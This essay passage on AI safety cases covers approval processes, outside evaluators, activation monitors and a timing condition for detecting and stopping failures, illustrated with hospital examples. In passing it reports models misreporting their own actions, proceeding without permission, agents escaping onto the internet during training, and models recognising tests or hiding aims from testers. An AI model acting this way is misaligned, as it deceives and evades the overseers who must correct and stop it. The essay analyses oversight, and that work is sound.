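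Other parts of the list concern the people who decide. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, staff are to write down their dissents in advance, and the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist are to approve the run. After an incident, the company is to look for the root cause. This search relies on available understanding because it begins only after something has gone wrong, and it is the main reason to keep transcripts that agents cannot falsify. thezvi would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, and count a failed attempt at misbehaviour as an incident. thezvi thinks that even the whole list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

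By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so OpenAI both writes and judges its safety cases.

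Outsiders now check some of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is to have six people working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims the evaluators will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential evidence, so readers will have to take some conclusions on trust. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

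In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. The first test would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI left open who would enforce this.

### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI already monitors its models' activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect them at every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models. Like the alarm in Anthropic's sketch, the classifiers do not provide an account of the model's reasoning. Goodfire, another of the four outside organisations, will analyse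 models' internals during training.

However, when OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited the model's behaviour. thezvi reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing why it behaved this way, because a bad enough result justifies a refusal whatever the cause. Approving a model is harder, because the company needs grounds for thinking that its tests haven't missed a serious fault. Evidence from inside the model would be most useful for this. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a good example, because it bears on whether people can believe the other tests.

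### "No hidden aim" and "we would find the cause"

Suppose developer B writes in its safety case that its model has no hidden aim. Nobody has checked, but the three specialists could do so in two weeks. They could investigate whether or not the model had a hidden aim, so their ability to do it is no reason to believe the claim. If B's reviewers thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden aim before they heard about the specialists, their estimate should still be 10% afterwards. Only the results of an investigation can change that estimate, so B needs them by the day of the decision.

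Anthropic knows of no promising strategy for showing in general that a model is not malicious, and another of its sketches tries only to rule out one way that training could make a model malicious. An audit that finds nothing may lower the chance that the model is malicious only from 10% to about 8%. B should then report the 8% in its safety case, and the reviewers have to decide whether that is low enough for a model with these abilities.

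The claim "if the model fails, we will find the cause in time" is about B's staff. B can support it with records of earlier investigations, a drill in which a colleague plants a fault for the specialists to explain, and a rota naming the specialists. B needs this evidence on the day of the decision too, but it doesn't need an account of the failure, which hasn't happened yet.

B also can't substitute this claim for the claim about hidden aims. A model with a hidden aim might behave well until it could do great damage quickly, which would leave the specialists no early failure to investigate.

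### The timing condition

"In time" can be made precise by starting a clock when the failure begins. Somebody has to notice the failure, somebody has to work out an account of it, and somebody has to act on that account. Each step waits for the one before, so the times add up, and all of this has to be over before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>account</sub> + *t*<sub>respond</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

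The formula assumes that work on the account starts as soon as somebody notices the failure, which happens only if B has assigned people to it. Otherwise the left side must also include the time it takes to find people and free them from other work, which nobody can predict. The condition also fails if an account is available only in principle, because *t*<sub>account</sub> could then be trillions of years.

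None of these times is certain. Suppose B sets a time limit for each of the three steps and meets each limit 95% of the time. It could miss at least one limit in as many as 15% of cases, so it can guarantee meeting all three in only 85% of cases.

Two uses of B's model at the hospital show how the condition works. In one, the model writes letters telling discharged patients the date of their six-week check. After an update, it starts omitting some of the dates. A clerk compares a sample of letters with the calendar every Monday, so somebody notices within a week. By the time the cause is known, the model may have written 30,000 letters, and checking them all by hand at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The hospital needs to know why the model omits the dates to tell which letters to correct.

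In the other use, the model controls a pump that gives a patient a sedative overnight, and the model doubles a dose. A breathing alarm sounds after four minutes, and permanent injury may follow after ten.

| | Letters | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 7 days | 4 minutes |
| Derive an account | 14 days | 14 days |
| Respond | 5 days | 1 minute |
| Total | 26 days | 14 days and 5 minutes |
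| Irreversible harm | 42 days | 10 minutes |

The letters pass with 16 days to spare, provided the specialists can start at once. If the specialists were busy with another model for three weeks, the total would be 47 days and some patients would miss their checks.

The pump fails, and faster specialists wouldn't help much because they would have to find the cause in under five minutes. But a nurse can switch the pump off within a minute of the alarm, so the hospital can truthfully claim that it would *stop* the pump in time. The safety case for this use has to rest on the alarm and the nurse, or on what B knows about the model before anyone connects it to a pump.

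The same difference appears in OpenAI's monitoring figures, which give it some grounds for claiming that it could now stop an attack like the July incident in time, but not that it could explain one before the breach. In OpenAI's replay of the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. Staff would then have had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Stopping the attack would have taken up to about an hour, whereas METR's team needed six days on site to explain it.

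After an agent got onto the internet during training in September, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Such a halt gives people time to find an explanation only if stopping the model also stops the harm. If an agent has already copied itself to another computer, or a patient already has a sedative in her blood, the harm can continue while people look for an explanation.

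### The comparison with medicines

It may seem unfair to ask for any of this when regulators approve medicines that nobody can fully explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades but are still unsure how it works. Regulators mainly want trials showing that a drug does more good than harm.

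Drug trials provide behavioural evidence, which can be very strong. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, one can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. So a regulator can reasonably approve a drug without an account of how it works. But the inference depends on two conditions that drug regulators can usually check or assume and AI developers can't.

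A drug trial is a reliable guide only if later patients resemble the ones in the trial. Thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The company withdrew it in 1961 without needing to know how it caused the defects, which nobody could explain until much later. But doctors had taken years to notice the pattern, and by then the harm was irreversible. The questions people ask a language model differ from its tests far more than one patient's body differs from another's.

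The product also has to behave the same way in the trial as outside it. A language model might not, because unlike an aspirin tablet, it may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

A low failure rate is less reassuring for a model than for a drug. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty, a model that gives a million answers a day gives a thousand faulty ones. A doctor who hears of a side effect can stop prescribing the drug to her next patient, but copies of a model all have the same weights and can make the same mistake at the same time.

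### Whether behavioural evidence is enough

A developer might still hope to do without an account of a model's reasoning by testing its behaviour thoroughly and then releasing it in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. During limited internal use, OpenAI watched a model for long tasks fail in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

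That is a sensible way to deal with failures that people can notice and undo, and behavioural evidence seems to be enough for those. The timing condition still applies, but to stopping or correcting the model rather than explaining it. Behavioural evidence is also enough for a model too weak to do serious damage even if it tried, because it then matters much less whether the model has a hidden aim.

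Passing tests does not prove that a capable model has no hidden aim, because the model might be deceiving its testers, as Hubinger feared. More tests of a kind the model recognises would not reveal the deception.

Evidence from inside the model can fail too, since an alarm based on features is only as reliable as the experiments that tested it. A developer that wants to release a model capable of catastrophic damage should therefore present evidence from both inside and outside the model. Even with both, the remaining chance that the model has a hidden aim would probably be too high for many reviewers at present.

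### Who has to understand the case

Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. One person probably couldn't defend all of it and doesn't have to, but each claim needs someone responsible for it who can say what the evidence is, what would make the claim false, and what the company should do if it is. In A's case for the hospital, the specialist on doses could answer for the rate of wrong doses. The hospital's chief pharmacist would have to answer for the checks on unusual doses, since nobody at A knows whether they happen.

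Somebody must also hold the argument that connects the claims. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, each held by a different person and each with a 1% chance of being false. None of the ten people would worry about a 1% chance of error, but the chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 10%.

Several claims may also depend on the same assumption. In Anthropic's sketch, both the alarm and the experiment on recognising tests assume that features keep their meaning in new situations. If they don't, both claims lose their support, and specialists who each knew only one of the claims might not realise that both were affected. A company, like any group with a collective understanding, needs someone who knows the outline well enough to see such connections.

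The three senior people who approve a training run under OpenAI's guidelines could fill this role, but their signatures would not show that they understood the argument. A reviewer could test their understanding by picking one assumption and asking which claims they would withdraw if it were false.
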